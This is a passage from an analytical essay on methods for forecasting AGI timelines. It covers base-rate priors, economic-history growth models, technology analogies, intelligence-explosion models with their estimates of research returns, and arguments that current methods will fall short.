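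He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, assume a chance of 1/m, as if there had already been m imaginary years and one of them had succeeded. After n real years of failure, there has been one success in m + n years, so the chance for the next year is 1/(m + n). The chance of failing for k more years is

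(m+n−1)/(m+n) × (m+n)/(m+n+1) × … × (m+n+k−2)/(m+n+k−1)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (m+n−1)/(m+n+k−1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of success within k years = k / (m + n + k − 1)

By 2026 there had been 70 years of failure. Laplace's own rule, which uses m = 2, gives a 10/81 chance of success in the ten years to 2036, or about 12%. With m = 300, the chance is 10/379, or about 3%.

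Davidson rejected m = 2 because it implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the ten-year figure drops to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%. To choose a more sensible value, he looked at four reference classes. The third column below shows the formula's results for his values.

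| Reference class | First-year probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2026 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 (lower bound), 1/300 (conservative), 1/50 (optimistic) | 0.3%, 2.6%, 8% | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 5% | Somewhat informative |
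| Transformative technologies that people were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Below 6%, or 2.6% | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4% | Least informative |

Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. Because he had picked only successes, he adjusted the conservative estimate downwards. His limit for technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the whole method. If ten fields were each trying to build something transformative and the rule gave each a good chance of success, it would predict far more revolutions than anyone expects. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

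He chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central estimate of 1/300, but he called all of the arguments fairly weak and thought someone else's numbers could reasonably differ from his by a factor of three or more. If the imaginary years include one success, 1/300 implies that in 1956 there was an even chance that AGI would take more than about 300 years.

Counting effort instead of years raises the estimate if the number of researchers or the amount of computation is growing quickly, because the next decade will then include much more effort than the last one. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researchers' work and 15% counting computation. Using intuition, he gave each version 30% of the weight and gave the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failure to develop AGI so far. The result was 8% by 2036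 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

The starting date matters less if each year is weighted by technological progress. Counting every year equally since 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate work since then, lowers the 2036 estimate to about 0.2%. But technology changed very slowly for most of that time, so when Davidson weighted the years by progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 trials. With a first-year probability of 1/300, including them reduces his 2036 estimate from 4.2% to 3.1%.

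Davidson's analysis weakens the common sceptical argument that seventy years of failure are strong evidence that AGI is far away. With m = 300, those failures reduce the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. Anyone whose probability of AGI by 2036 was well below 5% when Davidson wrote must have been relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

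Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) identifies repeated, independent trials as a basic assumption of Davidson's model. A commenter on LessWrong's copy objected that there is no clear "first trial" of AGI and no sensible probability to give it. Davidson accepts that the trials are unrealistic but argues that his results come from his inputs rather than this assumption. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simpler model to within a factor of two. This answers the objection about trials fairly well, but it does less to answer the objection about the first probability, which remains a judgement based on loosely similar cases.

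The method deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving. Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. Today it means the method excludes every measurement of what AI can do, including the growth in METR's time horizons. His result is best used as a prior. If someone judged that all the other evidence was ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036, the odds formula would raise the 3% figure to 21% and the 12% figure to 58%, so the choice of m still matters a great deal even after fairly strong evidence. The prior already accounts for the failure to build AGI so far, so that failure should not count again as evidence.

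### Does economic history point to another acceleration?

Davidson's method treats AGI as a research goal. Other forecasters start from its expected effect, a sharp rise in economic growth, and ask whether anything similar has happened before. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, and Karnofsky says this makes him sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. Over a longer period, though, growth has mostly accelerated.

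In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy's doubling time was roughly constant. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years after they began farming and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Growth became almost 300 times faster in the first transition and 60 times faster in the second. If a third transition speeds growth up by a similar factor, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thinks machine intelligence is the most likely cause of such a transition.

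David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), used one equation for the whole of economic history instead of separate modes. Leaving out its random shocks and a smaller term, it is

growth rate = a × (size of the economy)^b

If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is greater than zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, perhaps because more people and more wealth produce more ideas. With b = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next two take 50 and 25, and the economy reaches infinite size after 200 years. A real economy can't do that, so the equation must stop holding before then, but it can still suggest when growth might become extremely fast. Karnofsky reports that Roodman's projection implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

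Ben Garfinkel questions both the data and the fit in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Nobody recorded the size of the world's economy or population in 5000 BC, so modern figures for such dates are largely guesswork. A curve that fits them closely may only be matching the assumptions behind them. He also argues that much of the evidence for acceleration comes from the industrial revolution. A long period of slow growth followed by a single jump fits the record about as well, and would give no reason to expect another jump.

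The last two centuries also pose a problem for Roodman's projection. His equation implies that growth should have kept accelerating as the economy became vastly larger, but in the richest countries it has slowed. Karnofsky suggests this could be a blip. He may be right, but the explanation is *ad hoc* unless it also predicts something we could observe before growth explodes.

Armstrong and colleagues used their counterfactual resilience test to check whether Hanson's pattern would have held if history had gone slightly differently, and they thought it would not. A different climate could have confined early humans to certain regions and changed the dates of hunting and farming. The ancient Greeks might have started a slower industrial revolution, or Europe might have lacked coal and started later. Details of modern society could also make AI much easier or harder to build. If the transitions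 could easily have happened at other times, the gaps between them can't be used to predict when the next will come.

Moore's law, which they thought would pass the same test, also describes dozens of doublings, whereas Hanson has only two transitions between growth modes, which almost any rule can fit.

The test relies on people's intuitions about events that never happened, so it is better at exposing assumptions than at disproving a model. It also weakens Hanson's dates more than his general point. If farming had begun three thousand years later, people would still have twice found ways to make their economy grow many times faster. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who says the world doesn't change that much, but it offers very little support for a date of 2045 over 2145.

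### The comparison with electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity to argue that its economic effects will take decades. The economist Paul David described electricity's slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Companies were running central power stations by the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

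The reasons for the delay make this a much better analogy than Reid's. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. Giving each machine its own motor brought large gains because owners could then arrange the factory around the flow of work, but this required new buildings and new ways of managing people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need similar changes before they benefit fully from AI. They also expect slow adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

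There are three good replies. AI may spread faster than electricity did, because it is software that people can use on the computers and networks they already have. It may also need less reorganisation. Factories had to adapt to electric motors, but an AI system that could do everything a remote worker does could take over an existing job, reading the same messages and using the same programs. Finally, AI may speed up its own improvement, whereas electricity could not help engineers design the next generation of motors.

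Today's AI falls well short of a complete remote worker, so the second reply is about a future system. Until such a system exists, firms have to decide which parts of a job to hand over to AI and who will check the results, the kind of reorganisation that slowed electrification. Even after it exists, laws and professional rules could delay adoption. The third reply can't be assessed until there is evidence about whether AI can improve AI quickly.

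The comparison is directly relevant to forecasts of when AI will change the world economy as much as the industrial revolution did. It has little relevance to forecasts of when a company could automate its own research, because that company would not have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt AI.

Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain the later date partly by the need for economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to both questions to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt. The 69-year gap is therefore more likely to come from the wording of the questions than from a belief in slow diffusion, so it adds little independent support for a long delay.

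Electricity is also only one case, and smartphones spread faster. According to the Pew Research Center, most American adults owned a smartphone by 2013, six years after the first iPhone. Buying a phone requires much less change than rebuilding a factory, so someone who expects AI to spread like smartphones needs to show that using AI well requires little change beyond buying it.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

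Both uses of economic history concern the whole economy. Forecasters can also check how often a single technology suddenly leaps ahead of its own trend, because a leap in AI could bring transformative AI sooner than any extrapolation suggests. AI Impacts, the research group that supplied Davidson's figures on mathematical conjectures, looked for such leaps in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The study covered just under forty trends, including ship size, explosive power and the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic.

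They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new invention raised it by 150 units at once, the jump counted as 150 years of progress. They found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress on at least one measure. These include the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, and the 1987 discovery of a material that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors.

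Ten jumps in just under forty trends, or about one in four, overstates the chance that AI will jump, for two reasons. The researchers went looking for jumps, partly by asking people to suggest examples, so their sample almost certainly contains more than a random one would. Many of the trends also cover long periods. If they averaged a century each, ten jumps would mean about one for every 400 years of a trend, or a 2% to 3% chance in any ten-year period.

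A jump on one measure may also make little practical difference. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is one of the ten because it was so much larger than earlier ships, but it was a commercial failure. The transatlantic telegraph cable of the same year, also among the ten, stopped working within weeks. The study is good evidence that technology sometimes leaps ahead, but the base rate is low, so anyone who predicts a leap in AI needs a specific reason to expect one, such as a new method whose early results are far above the trend.

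### What people mean by "the outside view"

People often call all of these methods "the outside view", which originally meant judging a project by the record of similar projects instead of by its own plan. Kahneman's curriculum team is the standard example. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complains that the term now covers many methods that have little in common, including extending a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts, averaging several opinions, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing a claim because it sounds strange. He recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method.

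Kokotajlo has a good point, because evidence for one of these methods doesn't automatically support the others. Armstrong and colleagues cite research showing that the outside view improves predictions in some fields, but the people in that research could find a group of similar cases and count the results. The research provides no reason to trust Roodman's curve or the comparison with electricity, though either might be right.

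The label "outside view" also tends to end arguments too early because it makes a forecast sound like a neutral fact. One person can use it to say that AGI is decades away, while another can apply it to Hanson's growth modes and reach the opposite conclusion. Once they name their methods, they can discuss whether the old population figures are reliable or whether offices resemble steam-powered factories.

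### A procedure for using base rates

No rule picks out the correct reference class, but forecasters can make it harder to choose one for its answer.

1. Decide whether the forecast is about what AI can do or about its effect on the world. Mathematical conjectures might help with the first, and electrification with the second.

2. Before looking up any results, write down several reference classes that an informed critic would accept. Include at least one that you expect to give an early date and one that you expect to give a late date.

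3. For each class, explain why membership should affect the answer, and note any difference that might defeat the comparison. Drop a class only for a reason that would still apply if its result had suited you.

4. Decide how you will count. Davidson's estimates for 2036 nearly quadrupled when he counted computation instead of years, so this choice can matter as much as the class. Check how someone selected the cases, since lists of successes and lists of famous jumps both leave out ordinary failures.

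5. Calculate a result for every class and report the whole spread, along with any weights used to combine them.

Using only the formula and Davidson's first-year probabilities for ambitious technologies, a forecaster in 2026 would put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 0.3% and 8%, with a conservative estimate of 2.6%. Laplace's rule gives 12%, and counting researchers or computation would raise the figures. A forecaster who published only the 0.3% or only the 12% would have calculated correctly, but readers couldn't tell how much the result depended on the choice of first-year probability.

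## Checking theoretical arguments

A forecaster who extends a trend or historical pattern to 2036 needs a reason to think it will continue. A theory can provide that reason, or a reason to expect the trend to speed up or stop. Some researchers expect steady AI progress because errors have fallen predictably as models have grown. Others expect AI to speed up its own development, and still others think current methods will stall before they reach human-level ability.

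To get a date from a theory, a forecaster needs measured values for the quantities in it, assumptions that other people can check, and an estimate of when the process will start. A claim such as "AI will improve AI" does not give a date by itself, because it would be true whether the improvement took a month or a century. The intelligence explosion is a good example to examine because researchers have turned the original verbal argument into a formula.

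### From Good's argument to a formula

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

That was too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the process runs short of something it needs. For example, each machine could design a better one but take longer to do so than the machine before it.

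*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) made the argument precise enough to test. Sceptics often say that building better computer chips takes too long for AI progress to explode, so Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if the supply of chips stayed fixed and only the software improved.

Whether the feedback loop between AI and AI research speeds up depends on r, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

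Suppose r is 2 and researchers have done 100 units of work so far. Efficiency doubles when the total reaches 141, because 141 is halfway to 200 in proportional terms, and it doubles again at 200. The first doubling takes 41 units of work and the second takes 59. But if AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. The second doubling therefore takes only 0.71 times as long as the first. In general,

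time for each doubling ÷ time for the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 0.7, the first doubling takes 169 units of work and the second takes 455. Even with twice as many researchers, the second takes 1.35 times as long as the first. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The table applies the formula to ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient. It assumes that the first doubling takes one month, a figure Eth and Davidson chose for illustration.

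| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14 months |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

Values of r just above and below 1 give fairly similar results for the first ten doublings, although people often treat r = 1 as the line between an explosion and a disappointment. Even with r = 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient in the first year. The length of the first doubling matters at least as much as r, and that length depends on how many AI researchers a company can run at the start.

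If r stays above 1 forever, the formula implies infinite progress in a finite time. With r = 2 and a first doubling of one month, this would happen after about three and a half months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports that Chan and colleagues, who make a similar argument, treat this result as the point where the model breaks down. That reading is right because physical limits would reduce r at some stage, though nobody knows how much progress would come first.

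### What the simplest model assumes

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- AI systems do all the research.
- Doubling software efficiency is worth exactly as much as doubling the number of researchers.
- Ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one researcher working for ten months.
- A fixed supply of chips does not limit the experiments that researchers need.
- Training a new AI system takes no significant time.
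- The value of r stays constant and is the same for AI researchers as it was for people.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the third assumption is unrealistic, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for this would bring all the results closer to those for r = 1. The last assumption cannot hold indefinitely, but they see no reason for the limit to be only just above the level of the first systems able to automate AI research. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, whereas developers were already using nearly 10²⁶ to train the largest AI models. This suggests room for at least a hundredfold improvement in training, though this estimate relies on the kind of comparison between brains and computers that Yudkowsky rejected.

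The second assumption is that quality and quantity are interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. He separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on tasks it has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. In his model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly, because the tasks that still need people limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, and the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

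### How well anyone knows r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a typical improvement of 28% a year and growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. This gives an r of about 4, which they advise readers to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

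Eth and Davidson took their other estimates from Epoch AI's studies of particular fields. For image recognition, r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson argued that these figures leave out both improvements made after a model's initial training and entirely new abilities, and that including each might double r. Their best guess was that r is between 1 and 4. Under the earlier procedure's labels, the estimates for separate fields are data plus a model, and the adjustments are judgement.

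Tadepalli compares his own estimate with earlier ones, including one for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Main basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Computing power needed for the same performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli got 1.07 by dividing the logarithm of annual growth in efficiency (about 2.5 times) by the logarithm of annual growth in research staff (about 2.4 times). Small errors in either figure could move the result below 1. In the simplest model, if the first doubling takes one month, a thousandfold improvement would take about 300 years at the lower end of his range and less than three months at the upper end.

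He also ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs, and both of his conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The simulations leave out the possibility that experiments or training runs need more computing power. His capability estimate uses METR's time horizons to work out what share of research AI can do, so it has the same problems as other conclusions drawn from those measurements.

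Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but they are not independent. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden say that their paper and Eth and Davidson's drew heavily on the same research. A mistake in that research would affect both papers. The estimates also come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. If new chips were responsible for much of the progress, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips.

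### Whether experiments need more computing power

The strongest objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is that a shortage of chips could hold back research. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers. If an AI company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no additional chips, most of these researchers might spend their time waiting to try out their ideas.

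Eth and Davidson offer several replies. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Large numbers of AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, find mistakes before running them and stop them once the answer was clear. They could also concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as writing better instructions for existing models.

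These replies work only if small experiments remain informative. Eth and Davidson concede that once the best models are far larger than today's, researchers may no longer learn much from experiments on models the size of GPT-3. Useful experiments would then need more compute as the models improved, which could cancel out the efficiency gains from better software.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can substitute for computing power. They looked at how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make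 up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips eventually limits what any number of researchers can do.

Whitfill and Wu's first model counted all research computing power equally and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible. Their second model counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, and gave an elasticity of about zero. If the second model is right, an explosion could happen only if each discovery made later ones much easier to find, in which case human researchers could have set one off by themselves. They consider that fairly implausible.

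The data cannot show which model is right. They consist of 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. They based this assumption on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%. An error in the assumed proportion would not matter if the true proportion had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

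The bottleneck objection therefore shows only that a software explosion might fail. Someone who uses it to argue that transformative AI will arrive late has to defend the second model, just as someone who expects an explosion has to defend the first.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis he criticises is that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and gives four reasons to doubt that growth could continue for long enough:

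- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- Progress stalls when one essential part of a process fails to improve.
- Physical resources, such as energy and materials for chips, are limited.
- Large improvements in hardware and software may produce much smaller improvements in intelligence.

Computer chips are the standard example of the first problem. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But ideas can become harder to find while r stays well above 1. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that the price of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research, though some of the decline came from mass production and practice rather than research. Thorstad's point rules out assuming that progress will be effortless,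 but it does not show that difficulty will grow faster than the number of AI researchers.

The second problem is harder to answer. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers find a way to run one of them with almost no computing power. Training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on that process achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends when the other process limits progress. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, so such a spurt seems quite likely.

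Eth and Davidson respond to the point about physical resources by saying that their argument doesn't require any more chips. It also doesn't require a scale of intelligence, which matters for Thorstad's last point. They count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. This makes the claim measurable in principle, but it again assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable.

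Thorstad's arguments against a singularity count more against forecasts of vastly superhuman AI than against forecasts of transformative AI. Transformative AI might require much less than machines many times more intelligent than people. A thirtyfold improvement in software followed by a slowdown would not be a singularity, but it could be enough for transformative AI if AI were already close to doing most scientific work.

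### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems can keep increasing the rate of progress without any growth in human staff or computing power. It doesn't require AI to have taken over all the research. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the result is more than 1:

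returns to research × research gain from better AI × gain in AI from better software

The first quantity is essentially r. They set it at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. For the third quantity, they estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. The loop would keep going only if those 4.5 points at least doubled research productivity, a gain of roughly 15% per point.

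They compare this with a rough estimate of the actual productivity gain per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was still unclear. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

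On these figures, the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the shortfall may be larger. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so its current value could be much higher than the average since early 2025.

The conclusion is also sensitive to r. Raising r from 1 to Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 cuts the threshold to about 8% per point, so 9% would be just enough. There are also reasons to lower r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than before, the same growth in efficiency implies a lower r.

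METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the calculation "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's newer estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled doesn't settle the question either, because a company can speed up while it is adding chips even if its progress would slow down without them.

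Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce transformative AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Automated researchers might become very good at making training cheaper but learn little about running a hospital or a laboratory. Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress, for example if automated researchers discovered a way for AI to learn new jobs from very few examples. A forecast that goes directly from automated AI research to a transformed economy depends on narrow progress leading to broad progress.

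### The argument that current methods will fall short

The opposing theory is that current methods cannot produce human-level AI, however much companies spend on them. Its best-known defender is Yann LeCun, who helped pioneer the neural networks behind today's AI. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level AI. He argues that a system needs an internal model of how the world works that can predict the results of its actions, and that learning to predict text does not provide one.

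"Human-level" is too vague to test, so it helps to work out what AI systems would be unable to do in the next few years if the theory were true. LeCun has sometimes made predictions this specific. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022, he said that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly, so this version of the theory was wrong.

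He has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a fixed chance e of making a fatal mistake with each word, then

chance of a correct answer of n words = (1 − e)^n

If an AI system makes an average of one mistake per thousand words, and any mistake ruins the answer, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being correct and a 10,000-word answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Long tasks would then succeed only if mistakes were extremely rare. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that every mistake is fatal is wrong for AI systems that can correct their own work. Such systems now complete programming tasks that take people many hours, partly because they can run their code, see that it fails and fix it.

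A third version holds that AI systems mostly repeat patterns from their training and so will fail at anything really new. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to examine this. In the original format, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should help little.

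The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The best AI systems scored only a few percent at first, but the top score passed 50% by December. In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver must explore unfamiliar games and discover their goals without instructions. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best AI score of 0.5% at release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% in September.

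Anyone who said in March 2026 that current methods could not cope with unfamiliar games now has to explain that rise in scores. Companies may have trained their models on similar games, so the scores could overstate how well the systems would handle other new situations. But such training cannot fully explain the rise if the hidden games differ enough to require new reasoning, and the theory gave no reason to expect such fast progress.

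GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the information the model keeps as it works. The model therefore still had trouble managing a long record of past events in the standard setting, but other software could largely make up for this weakness. The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and mastering a game is still far easier than mastering a profession.

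Some versions of the theory have not been refuted. One is that predicting text is insufficient by itself. Today's systems also learn by trial and error and use tools, so their success doesn't refute this claim. But it matters little for forecasts, because companies are not limiting themselves to predicting text. A stronger version is that current methods cannot produce a system that learns an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee does, or that handles the physical world as well as a person. The ARC-AGI results hardly test either claim.

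Even if that version is right, it doesn't imply a late date. Systems that cannot learn a new job might still automate enough AI research to discover the missing method. LeCun's theory supports a long delay only if AI research itself requires the missing ability. Good judgement about which ideas to pursue may be such an ability, but this needs a separate argument.

### What scaling laws predict

People who expect current methods to keep working often appeal to scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's size and training to its errors. Sarma and colleagues list them among the inputs to forecasts that carry real predictive information. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training compute-optimal large language models* (2022):

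training error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of words or parts of words in its training data. Training error measures how badly the model predicts the next word or part of a word. Researchers at Epoch AI later found somewhat different constants, but the general form has held up well.

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text, has a predicted error of 1.94. Making both numbers ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computing power and reduces the predicted error to 1.81. A company can use such predictions to decide how large a model to train, and can find out fairly quickly whether they were right.

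The formula cannot be used to predict what a model with an error of 1.81 can do. GPT-3 was largely a bigger version of GPT-2, but it could translate between languages and write working computer code, which GPT-2 mostly could not. Nobody could have predicted those abilities from the error. The error cannot fall below 1.69 because no model of this kind can predict some parts of text, such as which name a novelist will choose for a character. This is a limit on predicting text, not on intelligence, so the formula gives no reason to think that ability stops improving as the error approaches 1.69.

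Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, but Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for it remain largely unpublished. They also found little direct evidence on how much improvements in AI raise economic output. In one survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A forecaster who uses a scaling law to predict transformative AI therefore also needs evidence that lower error leads to useful ability and that useful ability leads to economic change.

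### Questions to ask about a theory

Supporters of a theoretical argument should name an observation that would count against it. If r is well above 1, software should improve faster and faster as AI does more of the research, even at a company with a fixed number of staff and chips. If AI were doing nearly all the research at such a company and each doubling still took longer than the last, that would be strong evidence against an explosion. LeCun's supporters should similarly name a task that they think current methods will still fail at by a given date, and accept that they were wrong if those methods succeed by then.

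In Tadepalli's simulations, the growth of software efficiency matters more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Davidson and Houlden also treat the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software as separate inputs, because r alone cannot determine how fast or how far progress would go. The bottleneck objection depends on how well researchers can substitute for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure this by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more chips. The theory that current methods will fall short has no comparable parameter, so it is hard to use for estimating how long a delay would last.

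One way to check a theoretical argument is to ask whether its defenders changed an assumption to save it from an objection. Moving the intelligence explosion from hardware to software answered an objection about slow chip production, but it also produced a new prediction about progress with fixed chips, which makes the change legitimate by Lakatos's standard. Changing the definition of success is more suspicious. METR's note reports that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any case of AI helping to improve AI, while others reserve it for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. Someone who predicted the fully autonomous kind cannot count programmers' current use of AI to write code as success. Similarly, someone who said that language models could never solve unfamiliar problems cannot rescue the claim by deciding that any system that solves them is not a language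 model.

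## Checking what a model's internal consistency shows

Many forecasters combine trends, analogies and theory in a model that calculates dates from assumptions. If the assumptions contradict each other, they can't all be true, and the model must be fixed or rejected. But consistency doesn't show that a forecast is right, because many consistent models give different dates. For example, if one forecaster assumes that task length doubles every four months and another assumes every eight, both models can be consistent, but the second forecaster will predict that reaching a given task length takes twice as long. Only evidence from outside the models can show which forecast is closer to the truth.

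### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project released a forecasting model with *AI 2027* in April 2025 to explain why it took such an early date seriously. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, defined as a system that could do any coding task an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

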